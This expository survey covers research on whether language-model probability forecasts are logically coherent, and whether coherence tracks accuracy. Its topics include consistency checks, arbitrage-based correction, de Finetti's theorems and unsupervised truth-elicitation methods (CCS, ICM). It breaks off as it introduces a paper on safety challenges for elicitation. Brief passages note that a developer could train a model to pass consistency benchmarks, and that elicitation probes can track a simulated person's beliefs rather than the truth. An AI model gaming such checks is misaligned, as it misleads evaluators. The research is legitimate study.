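| COND | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| CONDCOND | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| AND | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| NEGATION | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| PARAPHRASE | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| CONSEQUENCE | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| ANDOR | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| BUT | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| EXPEVIDENCE | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| OR | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
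| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The correlation of 0.92 for COND is the highest of forty, so it is probably partly due to luck. But COND and CONDCOND did well in all four columns, which is hard to explain by chance. NEGATION, the most obvious check, was useful on the platform questions but not on the news questions. The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of check. For EXPEVIDENCE on the platform questions, the same forecasts gave a correlation of 0.20 with one metric and 0.77 with the other.

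On the news questions, COND, CONDCOND and BUT have the three highest correlations by the arbitrage metric. They are also the three checks that the always-50% forecaster fails. This is probably because a forecaster can pass the other checks by staying close to 50%, even though this worsens its Brier score. The pattern doesn't fully hold on the platform questions, where BUT's correlation by the same metric was only 0.20.

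There were only 14 forecasters on the platform questions and 12 on the news questions. With 12 independent forecasters, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 in magnitude to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Neither the combined arbitrage figure of 0.49 nor NEGATION's −0.36 does. The forecasters were also not independent, because many were the same model with a different prompt.

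The researchers left out forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time. One was the smallest Llama model when it answered directly. They did this because including very weak models that were both inaccurate and inconsistent would have made the correlations look stronger. The results therefore describe only forecasters with some skill.

The researchers acknowledge that general ability could explain much of the relationship, because a more capable model may be better at both logic and forecasting. To gauge this, they also correlated Brier scores with error rates on the college-level part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. MMLU was almost as good a guide to forecasting accuracy as the combined arbitrage metric, with correlations of 0.55 versus 0.62 on the platform questions and 0.38 versus 0.49 on the news questions. COND was clearly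 better than MMLU, at 0.92 and 0.71.

FutureSearch looks for subtler inconsistencies, because plain logical rules now catch only very bad forecasters. In its example, an agent puts the chance of Russia invading a European country other than Ukraine at 8%, and the chance of it invading Austria at 7%. These numbers break no law of probability, but they imply that if Russia does invade another European country, there is a 7-in-8 chance that it invades Austria. FutureSearch had a model revise such forecasts until they fitted together, and measured the size of the revisions. Across nine agents, the ranking by this measure had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking by accuracy. However, the measure depends on the model's view of what is plausible as well as on logic, so a large revision does not prove that the agent was wrong.

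### Correcting forecasts by betting against them

If consistent forecasters tend to be accurate, making a forecaster more consistent might make it more accurate. The arbitrage calculation suggests a way to do this, because it produces a new set of consistent prices as well as a profit. Paleka and colleagues built a program called ArbitrageForecaster based on this idea.

When someone asks the program about an event, it writes a related question, such as whether the event will fail to happen. It asks an ordinary forecaster, here GPT-4o-mini, each question separately. It then calculates the prices that would guarantee a trader the most profit, and reports the trader's price for the original event. If GPT-4o-mini gives the event 50% and its opposite 60%, the program reports 45%. If GPT-4o-mini gives two wordings of the same question 70% and 40%, the program reports 55.5%, their average on the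 log-odds scale.

One correction may leave the answers inconsistent. Suppose GPT-4o-mini gives 50% to a question, 60% to a rewording, and 70% to a rewording of the rewording. The program combines the first two answers to report about 55% for the original question, and the last two to report about 65% for the first rewording. These are still about 10 points apart, so the researchers applied the program to its own output, up to four times. They proved that if the answers settle at values strictly between 0 and 1, violations of the check being corrected shrink towards zero.

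Correcting a forecast on all ten checks takes 49 model calls, and each further round multiplies the number by 49. They estimated that each question would cost about two cents for one round and about $2,500 for four. Because of this cost, they tested only NEGATION, PARAPHRASE, the two together, and EXPEVIDENCE. They applied EXPEVIDENCE up to four times in a row, with a new related question each time. The table shows the results on the news questions after four rounds. The first four columns of figures give the share of question sets that failed.

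| Version | NEGATION | PARAPHRASE | EXPEVIDENCE | COND | Average profit, ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, uncorrected | 43% | 27% | 27% | 88% | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Corrected on NEGATION | 9% | 17% | 25% | 96% | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Corrected on PARAPHRASE | 44% | 3% | 28% | 95% | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Corrected on both | 6% | 2% | 21% | 98% | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Corrected on EXPEVIDENCE | 53% | 18% | 20% | 87% | 0.017 | 0.173 |

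Every version became more consistent on the check it corrected, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. Correcting on NEGATION made the forecasts less accurate and raised the average guaranteed profit on COND from 0.062 to 0.131.

A drift towards 50% could explain much of this. The 2023 tests showed that models sometimes overlook the word "not". If a model gives an event 10%, then misreads the negated question and gives that 10% too, the trader's compromise is 50%. Many such corrections would make the forecasts resemble those of the always-50% forecaster, which passes NEGATION, fails COND and has a Brier score of 0.25. Consistent with this, results on COND, CONDCOND and BUT got worse. However, results on AND and ANDOR also got worse, and the always-50% forecaster passes both, so the explanation is incomplete.

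EXPEVIDENCE did better than the overall verdict suggests. The average guaranteed profit fell on all ten checks, and the Brier score improved slightly. But this version also asked the model several related questions before answering, and the extra thought might have helped even without arbitrage. Paleka and colleagues suggest comparing it with a model that simply considers the same related questions in its reasoning.

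The experiments show that a program can lower its inconsistency score without forecasting any better, so training a model to lower the score might not improve its forecasts. A different kind of correction has since improved both consistency and Brier scores. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reconcile related forecasts using the reasoning behind them.

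### A benchmark for 2028

Consistency checks are most useful for questions whose answers are years away. Paleka and colleagues therefore had a language model write 900 questions that resolve in 2028, as if asked on 1 October 2024. The questions include whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union before 2028 and whether Australia's economy will grow by at least 3% in three consecutive years. From these they made 300 question sets for each of the ten checks, 3,000 in all.

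They tested one forecaster, GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning. It failed 66% of the COND sets, 49% of the NEGATION sets and 7% of the CONSEQUENCE sets.

The benchmark has no answers to leak into a model's training data, so a model that accidentally trains on the questions does not automatically gain an advantage. A developer could still deliberately train a model to pass these checks, and the researchers suggest that future benchmarks keep some questions secret. They consider the results the best available proxy for comparing models' long-term forecasting ability, but with many caveats. The correlations between consistency and accuracy come from questions that resolved within a few months in 2024, and nobody can yet test whether they hold over several years. When the 2028 questions resolve, researchers can score forecasts recorded years earlier and check whether the more consistent forecasters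 were also more accurate.

Other researchers already use the benchmark. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on about 52,000 forecasting questions written from news articles, rewarding it for accurate and well-calibrated answers. They did not train it for consistency, but found that its long-term predictions became much more consistent.

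## Coherence and accuracy measured side by side in 2026 models

In the 2024 study, more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, but the study tested few forecasters, and many were variants of the same model. In 2026, researchers measured coherence and accuracy together in a wider range of models, in one case on problems whose correct probabilities they could calculate. Two theorems that go back to de Finetti give a reason to expect coherence and accuracy to be linked, but they guarantee only a weak link.

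### De Finetti's theorem

Suppose a forecaster states probabilities p₁, …, pₙ for events E₁, …, Eₙ, and a bettor chooses a stake bᵢ for each event. The bettor gains bᵢ(1 − pᵢ) if the event happens and loses bᵢpᵢ if it does not. A negative stake is a bet against the event. A Dutch book is a choice of stakes that gives the bettor a profit in every possible outcome. De Finetti's theorem is that a finite set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists against it.

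One direction has a short proof. If a single probability distribution produces all the stated numbers, every bet and every combination of bets has an expected gain of zero under that distribution. A combination that always made a profit would have a positive expected gain, so none exists.

The other direction is easier to see as geometry. Each possible outcome can be written as a list of ones and zeros, with one entry per event. For an event and its opposite, the only possible lists are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of these lists, which here form the straight line between the two points. A forecast of 0.7 for the event and 0.4 for its opposite lies off that line. A boundary can always be drawn between such a point and the coherent region, and its slope gives the stakes for a Dutch book. In this case the bettor bets equally against the event and its opposite,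 as in the earlier example of the two tickets.

Philosophers disagree about why this should worry the forecaster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists several objections, including that a forecaster can refuse to bet or may never meet a clever bettor. Alan Hájek also noted that the same incoherent prices would give the forecaster a sure gain if the bets ran the other way, which is known as the "Czech Book" argument. These objections matter for language models because nobody bets against most of their forecasts. The second theorem avoids them because it is about accuracy, not money.

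### A better score in every outcome

*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves that for every incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set gets a better total score in every possible outcome, and that no coherent set can be beaten in this way. De Finetti began this work with squared errors, the basis of the Brier score, and Predd and colleagues extended it to all continuous, strictly proper scoring rules.

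For the forecasts of 0.7 and 0.4, the better alternative is 0.65 and 0.35. The table gives the summed squared errors.

| Forecasts for the event and its opposite | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.40 | 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.250 | 0.49 + 0.36 = 0.850 |
| 0.65 and 0.35 | 0.1225 + 0.1225 = 0.245 | 0.4225 + 0.4225 = 0.845 |

The summed squared error falls by 0.005 either way. This error is the squared distance between the forecast and the point that represents what happened. That point, the original forecast (0.7, 0.4) and the nearest point on the coherent line form a right-angled triangle. By Pythagoras' theorem, moving the forecast to that nearest point reduces the squared distance by the square of the length of the move, which is 0.005.

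This guaranteed gain is tiny compared with the 0.6 difference between the two columns. It also shrinks with the square of the inconsistency, so if two probabilities add up to 102% instead of 110%, it is only 0.0002. Large contradictions allow a larger gain. In an example from Predd and colleagues, a forecaster gives an event a 95% chance but gives a broader event that includes it only 55%. Changing both to 75% would reduce the total by at least 0.08 in every outcome.

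The theorem also compares an incoherent forecast only with certain coherent forecasts close to it. A forecast of 20% and 80% is coherent, but if the event happens, its total is 1.28, about five times as bad as the 0.25 for the incoherent 70% and 40%. Whether coherent forecasters are more accurate in practice is therefore an empirical question.

### Fifteen models and 100 stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar studied this with share prices in September 2026. They measured incoherence by the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee when the absolute stakes add up to no more than 1:

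profit = max over stakes b, with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1, of [ min over possible outcomes of Σ bᵢ(oᵢ − pᵢ) ],

where oᵢ is 1 if event i happens and 0 if it does not. This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve exactly. The 2024 arbitrage metric kept profits finite by letting prices move as the bettor traded. Here prices stay fixed and the cap on stakes does that job, so the two scales are not comparable.

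The profit is also the smallest amount such that changing each stated probability by at most that much can make the whole set coherent. For 0.7 and 0.4 it is 0.05, because moving each number by 0.05 is enough. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, points out that if the profit is zero, some probability distribution fits all the answers, so no further coherence test of the same answers could find a fault. The separate checks used in 2024 did not guarantee this.

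The sample was 100 stock-days, each one stock on one date between August and December 2025. Each prompt gave the model the stock's last 60 daily returns, scaled by their standard deviation, but not the company's name. The researchers divided the next day's return into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. These ranges can be combined into 16 events, and the researchers asked about the 14 that are neither impossible nor certain, each in a separate session.

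In one particularly incoherent set of answers, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is only 0.7833. A bettor who buys a third of a unit of each narrow range and sells a third of a unit of the wide one at these odds gains a third of the difference, or 0.01113, whatever the share price does.

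The most coherent of the 15 models was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with a mean profit of 0.002067. This is small, but rounding to four decimal places could account for at most 0.00005 of it. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, had a mean profit of 0.1994, nearly a hundred times as much. Brier scores ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157, but ranking the models by Brier score gave largely the same order as ranking them by mean profit, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

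The sample separated the models much better on coherence than on accuracy. Of the 105 possible pairs of models, 101 had a statistically clear difference in profit, and 32 had one in Brier score. Daily share prices are so unpredictable that luck affects any accuracy score based on 100 stock-days, whereas the profit depends only on the model's answers.

Memory could inflate the correlation, because several models had training data from after the sample period and might have remembered some of the returns. Andrews and Sarkar warn that this could affect accuracy scores, and add that a model that had memorised an outcome would have a profit of zero. Such a model could therefore look both accurate and coherent. GPT-OSS-120B could not have remembered the returns, because it came out before the first date in the sample.

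The other problem is that both measures come from the same 14 answers, so the second theorem already links them. On a stock-day with a profit of 0.2, about Mistral's average, at least one answer must move by 0.2 or more to restore coherence, but no answer needs to move by more than 0.2. The guaranteed improvement in the average Brier score is therefore between 0.003 and 0.04. The range across the 15 models was 0.019, so contradictions alone could explain anything from a small part of the worst models' disadvantage to all of it.

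### What makes a model less coherent

The remaining experiments used GPT-OSS-120B. The model was less coherent when asked about events that link two stocks or two days. For example, asking about combinations of two stocks' returns raised the mean profit by 0.0024, which is more than the model's total profit in the basic test. Adding questions can never lower the profit, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of equal size. Each set contained eight events, four about one stock or day and four about combinations. In some sets, combinations added up exactly to one of the simpler events (all four combinations for two stocks, two of the four for two days). The profit was higher for these sets than for sets without such combinations, by 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days.

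Irrelevant details had a larger effect. The researchers tested seven short notes from the person requesting the forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Most of them made the model significantly less coherent, and the worst raised the profit about tenfold. In one of the most harmful notes, the person said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. A number like that could pull the answers for an event and for its opposite in the same direction. Even a model that treated the remark as evidence about the stock should have moved the two answers in opposite directions.

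The model became more coherent when the prompt stated how often past returns had fallen in each range, but less coherent when the prompt told it to count them itself. It also became less coherent when the prompt named the company or added a recent headline about it.

Averaging up to five answers to each question helped only slightly, because in 95% of cases the model gave the same answer all five times. Asking all 14 questions together brought the profit close to the level rounding would produce. The model can evidently make its answers consistent with each other when it gives them together. A good result from asking the questions together is therefore poor evidence of how consistent a model's answers are across separate conversations with different people.

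The method also works on questions that have not resolved yet. When the researchers asked about a single trading day two, five or ten years ahead, the mean profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, three to four times the profit for the next day.

### Two routes to the same probability

Share prices show what happened, but not what the right probability was. Potash's October 2026 study used artificial problems in which the right probability follows from how the problem was built. In one, three news sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful or careless, and the model has to judge which from the source's past reports. The correct probability that the plant will close is 30.7%.

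There is a second way to reach this number. One of the sources, a gazette, reports that the plant will stay open. The correct probability that the gazette is careful is 25.8%. The chance of closure is 11.4% if it is careful and 37.4% if it is careless, so the overall chance is

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

This is the law of total probability. Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate call and compared the model's direct answer with the one calculated from its other answers. The other problems were about faulty pumps, batteries and chains of fictional claims. Some versions gave the model every rate it needed, while others gave only descriptions such as "usually".

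The residual is the difference in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), between the direct answer and the built-up answer. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. A residual can arise because the model is sensitive to wording, so that its answers scatter around a consistent view, or because its judgments conflict however the tester phrases the question.

To separate the two, Potash put some of the questions in three wordings, such as "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". The variation between wordings gives an estimate of the noise, σ². Averaging three residuals leaves a third of that noise, so the calculation is

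persistent residual² = mean of (average residual)² − σ²/3.

A noisy but coherent model should score about zero. The table shows results for seven models from six companies, with all values in log-odds. The last column is the average error of the direct answer against the correct probability.

| Model | Mean residual | Rewording noise | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
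| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.50 |

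The persistent residual can exceed the mean residual because it is a root mean square, which gives extra weight to large values. DeepSeek, for example, was almost exact on most problems and consistently wrong on a few.

Gemini and GLM had nearly the same mean residuals and sensitivity to wording. Most of GLM's inconsistency was noise, which averaging over several wordings would reduce, but much of Gemini's would remain. A fixed correction would not remove it either, because Gemini's direct answer was higher than its built-up one on some problems and lower on others. GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers in the share-price study, which rules out random variation between runs as a source of noise, but the model might still have answered differently if the question had been reworded.

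Results also vary with the method used to get a probability from a model. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. When they took the probabilities from the model's first output token, the two added up to 74% on average. When the model wrote its probabilities out, they added up to 105%. Li, He and Li also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Its average violation was 6.4 percentage points, about five times what its variation between repeated calls could explain.

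Longer reasoning did not make the models in Potash's study more coherent. The two most coherent used about 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while Grok, GLM and Gemini used between 4,400 and 7,200. Within each model, comparing different wordings of the same question also showed no effect of reasoning length.

### How much of the correlation is automatic

Within each model, problems with larger residuals tended to have larger errors. The rank correlations ranged from 0.40 for Haiku to 0.62 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the residual was above 0.5 as when it was at most 0.1, although GPT had only two residuals above 0.5 and Opus had only four.

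Part of this is a matter of arithmetic. If d is the direct answer, c the built-up answer and t the truth, all in log-odds, then

|d − c| ≤ |d − t| + |c − t|.

Two answers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. If they differ by 0.5, at least one must be wrong by 0.25 or more. The residual is therefore useful without an answer key, because it sets a minimum for the two errors combined. For the same reason, some correlation between residual and error would appear even if inconsistency had no other connection with poor judgment.

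If the two errors were independent, equally large on average and normally distributed, the rank correlation between the sizes of the residual and the direct answer's error would be about 0.37. Potash found higher correlations, though not much higher for Haiku. The comparison is rough because the two answers probably share some errors. If a model misreads the records, both answers may be wrong by the same amount, in which case the residual will be zero.

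A cleaner test measures coherence on one set of questions and accuracy on another. Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022) did this in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, with 268 people ranging from novices to poker experts. Participants estimated how often various three-card combinations would turn up in 1,000 deals, and answered equivalent questions about coloured balls. The questions came in groups of three that covered every possibility, so each group's answers should have added up to 1,000.

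The researchers compared each participant's coherence on one group of questions with their accuracy on a different group, in 30 combinations. The correlation was significantly positive in 25 of the 30 for novices, 16 for occasional players and 27 for experts, and never significantly negative. The two abilities are therefore linked, at least for people estimating odds that can be calculated mathematically. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the link reflects cognitive capacity or motivation more than knowledge of poker. General ability could play a similar role in language models.

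They also showed that using the same answers to measure both coherence and accuracy can create a spurious correlation. When they simulated an older study of snooker forecasts with completely random answers, two of its three measures of coherence still correlated with accuracy, at 0.19 and 0.24. Small studies can also miss a real link. An earlier survey of economists had found none, but they estimated that it had only a 21% chance of detecting one.

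### The coherent dogmatist

Andrews and Sarkar use an example to show that coherent forecasts need not be accurate. A forecaster that is certain every share price will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Its probabilities are all 0 or 1 and describe a single possible world, so nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

Such a forecaster could do badly on the share-price test. Suppose the forecaster is certain that every return will be in the highest of the four ranges. It gives 100% to the seven events that include this range and 0% to the other seven. Whenever the return lands in a different range, eight of the 14 answers are completely wrong, for a Brier score of 0.57. If returns reached the highest range one day in six, its average score would be about 0.48, more than double the worst score among the 15 models.

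A forecaster who answers 50% to everything would score 0.25, much better than the dogmatist, yet its answers are less coherent than those of any of the 15 models. It gives each of the four ranges a 50% chance, so its probabilities add up to 200%, and a bettor could guarantee a profit of 0.25. Ranking these two forecasters by coherence would put the less accurate one first.

The second theorem does not help here. No rival can beat the dogmatist in every outcome, because the dogmatist is perfectly right in one of them. That satisfies the theorem, however unlikely the outcome is.

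The correlation of 0.91 can still help compare models like those in the sample. Their developers trained them to answer questions well, and none of them behaves like a dogmatist. Among such models, coherence may be a sign of the care or ability that also produces accurate forecasts. If a model became coherent another way, such as by learning to give extreme but matching answers, the correlation would be no reason to trust its forecasts.

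A forecaster can also be calibrated without being coherent. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, describes a forecaster who always knows whether an event will happen and assigns it 0% or 100% accordingly, but always assigns 50% to the event not happening. If the event happens half the time, every stated probability matches the observed frequency, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated on each question. Yet the two probabilities always add up to 50% or 150% instead of 100%.

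Some inconsistencies prove that a model is miscalibrated. In the tests of Jev, exactly one of three labels applied to each text, so a statement that a particular label applied was true a third of the time. Jev gave these statements an average probability of 38%, and Li and colleagues could tell this was too high without knowing any of the correct labels. Kato worked out the general rule for the smallest calibration error compatible with a set of answers. If that minimum is zero, the answers may still be badly calibrated, but the rule cannot prove it. In tests of four systems on two collections of texts, Kato proved some miscalibration in seven of the eight combinations. The eighth had not passed a pilot test, so he did not take it further.

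Such a proof applies to a group of related answers and cannot identify the faulty one without further assumptions. Potash had the correct probabilities and could check which answer was further off. On problems with large residuals, the worse answer was usually the direct one for Gemini and the built-up one for Haiku and DeepSeek. A user without the answer key would not know which to keep. Always using the built-up answer would not solve this, because for every model it was closer to the truth on less than half of all the problems.

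The cause of the error was clear in one problem, which gave records of how 300 batteries had aged and asked what percentage would have kept their capacity if all of them had been charged slowly. DeepSeek answered 67.35%, the figure for the batteries that had actually been charged slowly. But the better production line was overrepresented among those batteries, and the correct answer was 60.5%. When Potash asked separately for each figure needed for the calculation, DeepSeek got them all right, and combining them gave 60.5%.

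In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) studied how incoherence affects decisions. They used statistical models that choose which data to collect next, and checked whether each model's current predictions matched the average of the predictions it expected to make after seeing the new data. Several standard formulas for choosing data are equivalent for a coherent model, but for every approximate model they tested, the formulas often chose different data. Their measure of incoherence indicated how easily a model's choices could be distorted in this way, but the harm from a distorted choice depended mainly on the accuracy of the model's predictions.

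## Consistency as a training signal

The tests so far check a given set of answers for contradictions. A program can also use the same relations to search for answers that fit together, then report them or train a model on them, without anyone knowing the truth. ArbitrageForecaster was a small attempt at this, and other researchers have tried it on a larger scale. As the coherent dogmatist illustrates, most questions have many consistent sets of answers, and at most one of those sets is entirely true. The result of any such method therefore depends on what else it uses to choose among them.

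### Looking for truth inside a model

A language model may give a false answer even when its internal state contains the right one, for instance because it learned to imitate people who hold a common misconception. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to read the right answer directly from the internal state, using a method they called contrast-consistent search (CCS).

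CCS takes a yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The model processes both versions, and the program records the activations, the numbers that the network computes along the way. A probe, here a simple linear classifier, converts the activations for each version into a probability that the version is true. Call these p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training adjusts the probe, but not the model, to minimise the average over all questions of

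(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 100%. A probe could achieve that by always answering 50%, so the second term penalises uncertain answers. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 1 and 0 give the minimum of zero. The program also averages the activations of all the "Yes" versions and subtracts that average from the activations of each one, then does the same for "No". Otherwise the probe could reach a low loss just by detecting which word came last.

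Swapping "true" and "false" leaves the loss unchanged, so training does not determine which of the probe's answers means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the better result, which makes small use of the answer key. On ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. Prompts containing wrong answers to earlier questions lowered one model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS accuracy stayed above 80%.

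Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would satisfy the consistency condition. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies it. Let h be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the rest. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a loss of

(h − h)² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0,

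which is the best possible. The property could be whether the question mentions an animal.

The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can represent them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. In one, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, and many of the CCS probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a less artificial version, they added a statement that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review.

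In another experiment, Alice disliked capitalism, so she answered the example questions wrongly when the text was about a company and correctly otherwise. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given. These probes did well on other topics, so they had learned the task.

Farquhar and colleagues also compared CCS with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the paired activations differ most, without using consistency. The two methods agreed more often than their accuracy alone would explain, which suggests that the consistency condition contributed little even when CCS worked. Farquhar and colleagues expected methods with additional consistency rules to have similar problems. A model trained on human text benefits from representing what various people believe, and those beliefs can be as consistent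 as the truth.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a second criterion. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), labels a collection of claims as true or false, using a pretrained model that has learned from text but has had no further training as an assistant. The claims might be that particular solutions to maths problems are correct. ICM looks for the set of labels with the highest score,

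U = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled claims) − I.

Here xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ its label. The sum measures mutual predictability, which is high if the model, after seeing all the other claims with their labels, would give each claim the label it already has. The term I counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both labelled true, and α sets the balance between the two parts. "Coherence" in the method's name refers mostly to mutual predictability, which is different from the coherence of probabilities.

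An example from the paper has four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, the reverse, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. To avoid contradictions, exactly one claim in each pair must be labelled true, which leaves four possible labellings. One favours honesty and cheating, and another favours lying and correct code, but no single idea of harmlessness explains either. The other two favour honesty and correct code, or lying and cheating. The labelling that favours honesty and correct code is more natural to the model, so it scores highest.

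With thousands of claims, a program cannot try every combination. ICM searches step by step:

1. The program gives random labels to a few claims, usually eight.
2. It picks another claim, preferring unlabelled ones that could contradict an existing label. It can also return to a claim it has already labelled.
3. The model labels this claim, with the other labelled claims in its prompt as examples.
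4. If the new label contradicts an old one, the program tries every consistent pair of labels for the two claims and chooses the pair with the highest score. This can overturn the old label.
5. The program keeps the change if it raises the total score. If the score changes by a negative amount Δ, the program keeps the change with probability exp(Δ/T), where T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on.

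The last step helps the search escape bad early labels. The program accepts a drop of 5 points about 61% of the time when T is 10, but less than 1% when T is 1. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, final accuracy on one task fell only moderately.

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on the finished labels. The table shows the accuracy of models trained on labels from different sources and of the best CCS probe.

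| Task | Human or benchmark labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | not tested |

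ICM came close to the benchmark's correct labels on three tasks. For the helpfulness task, the first column refers to labels from single crowd workers, which ICM outperformed. The blog task stands in for judgments beyond human ability, because people are poor at it. Five annotators gave perfectly consistent answers, but only about 60% were right.

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies and trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet on the resulting preferences. On average, it matched an assistant trained on Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. Another model trained to judge replies scored both assistants, so this comparison measures agreement with that model's standards.

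The contradiction rule mattered less than mutual predictability. Removing the rule made results on misconceptions only moderately worse, but on the helpfulness task ICM then nearly always gave every claim the same label, which makes labels very easy to predict. In another test, Wen and colleagues added random errors to the correct labels until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's. Training on these labels gave worse results than training on ICM's. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, better fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, a consistency check would also tend to miss ICM's errors.

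ICM can find only concepts that the pretrained model already associates with the task. To show this, the researchers invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and used ICM to judge which of two poems was better. It did no better than guessing, because the model did not associate mentions of the sun with good poems.

A later theory explains why this should be so. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, define the coherence of a set of answers as its joint log-probability under the model:

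log P(y₁ | x₁) + log P(y₂ | x₂, y₁) + log P(y₃ | x₃, y₁, y₂) + …

This method predicts each answer from the earlier ones, while ICM predicts it from all the others. Maximising this sum favours answers that can be described compactly using the model, much as a statistician favours a simple curve over one that passes through every point. Qiu and colleagues prove that the accuracy guarantee is strongest when the probabilities come from the closest available approximation to the process that generates the right answers. For language tasks, they take this to be a pretrained model. The knowledge therefore comes from pretraining, and the search only brings it out. If the pretrained model assigns high probability to a common error, the search can select that error.

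### A consistent answer to the wrong question

Suppose two maths problems each come with one right and one wrong proposed solution, and the prompt mentions a professor's answer to each problem. The professor is wrong about the first and right about the second. The table shows two ways to label the solutions.

| Claim | Labels that follow the maths | Labels that follow the professor |
|---|---|---|
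| Problem 1: solution A is correct | True | False |
| Problem 1: solution B is correct | False | True |
| Problem 2: solution A is correct | False | False |
| Problem 2: solution B is correct | True | True |

Both columns contain exactly one "True" for each problem, so neither contains a contradiction. With more problems, a model could work out the rule behind either column and use it to predict each label from the others. Labelling by the professor's answers only requires comparing two numbers, whereas labelling by the maths requires checking the solution, so a search for predictable labels may select the professor's answers.

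Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this with real models in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They argued that earlier evaluations had used unusually favourable data. In those datasets, truth was the most noticeable feature, true and false examples were about equally common, and every question had an answer the model could give. They built datasets that lacked each of these advantages.

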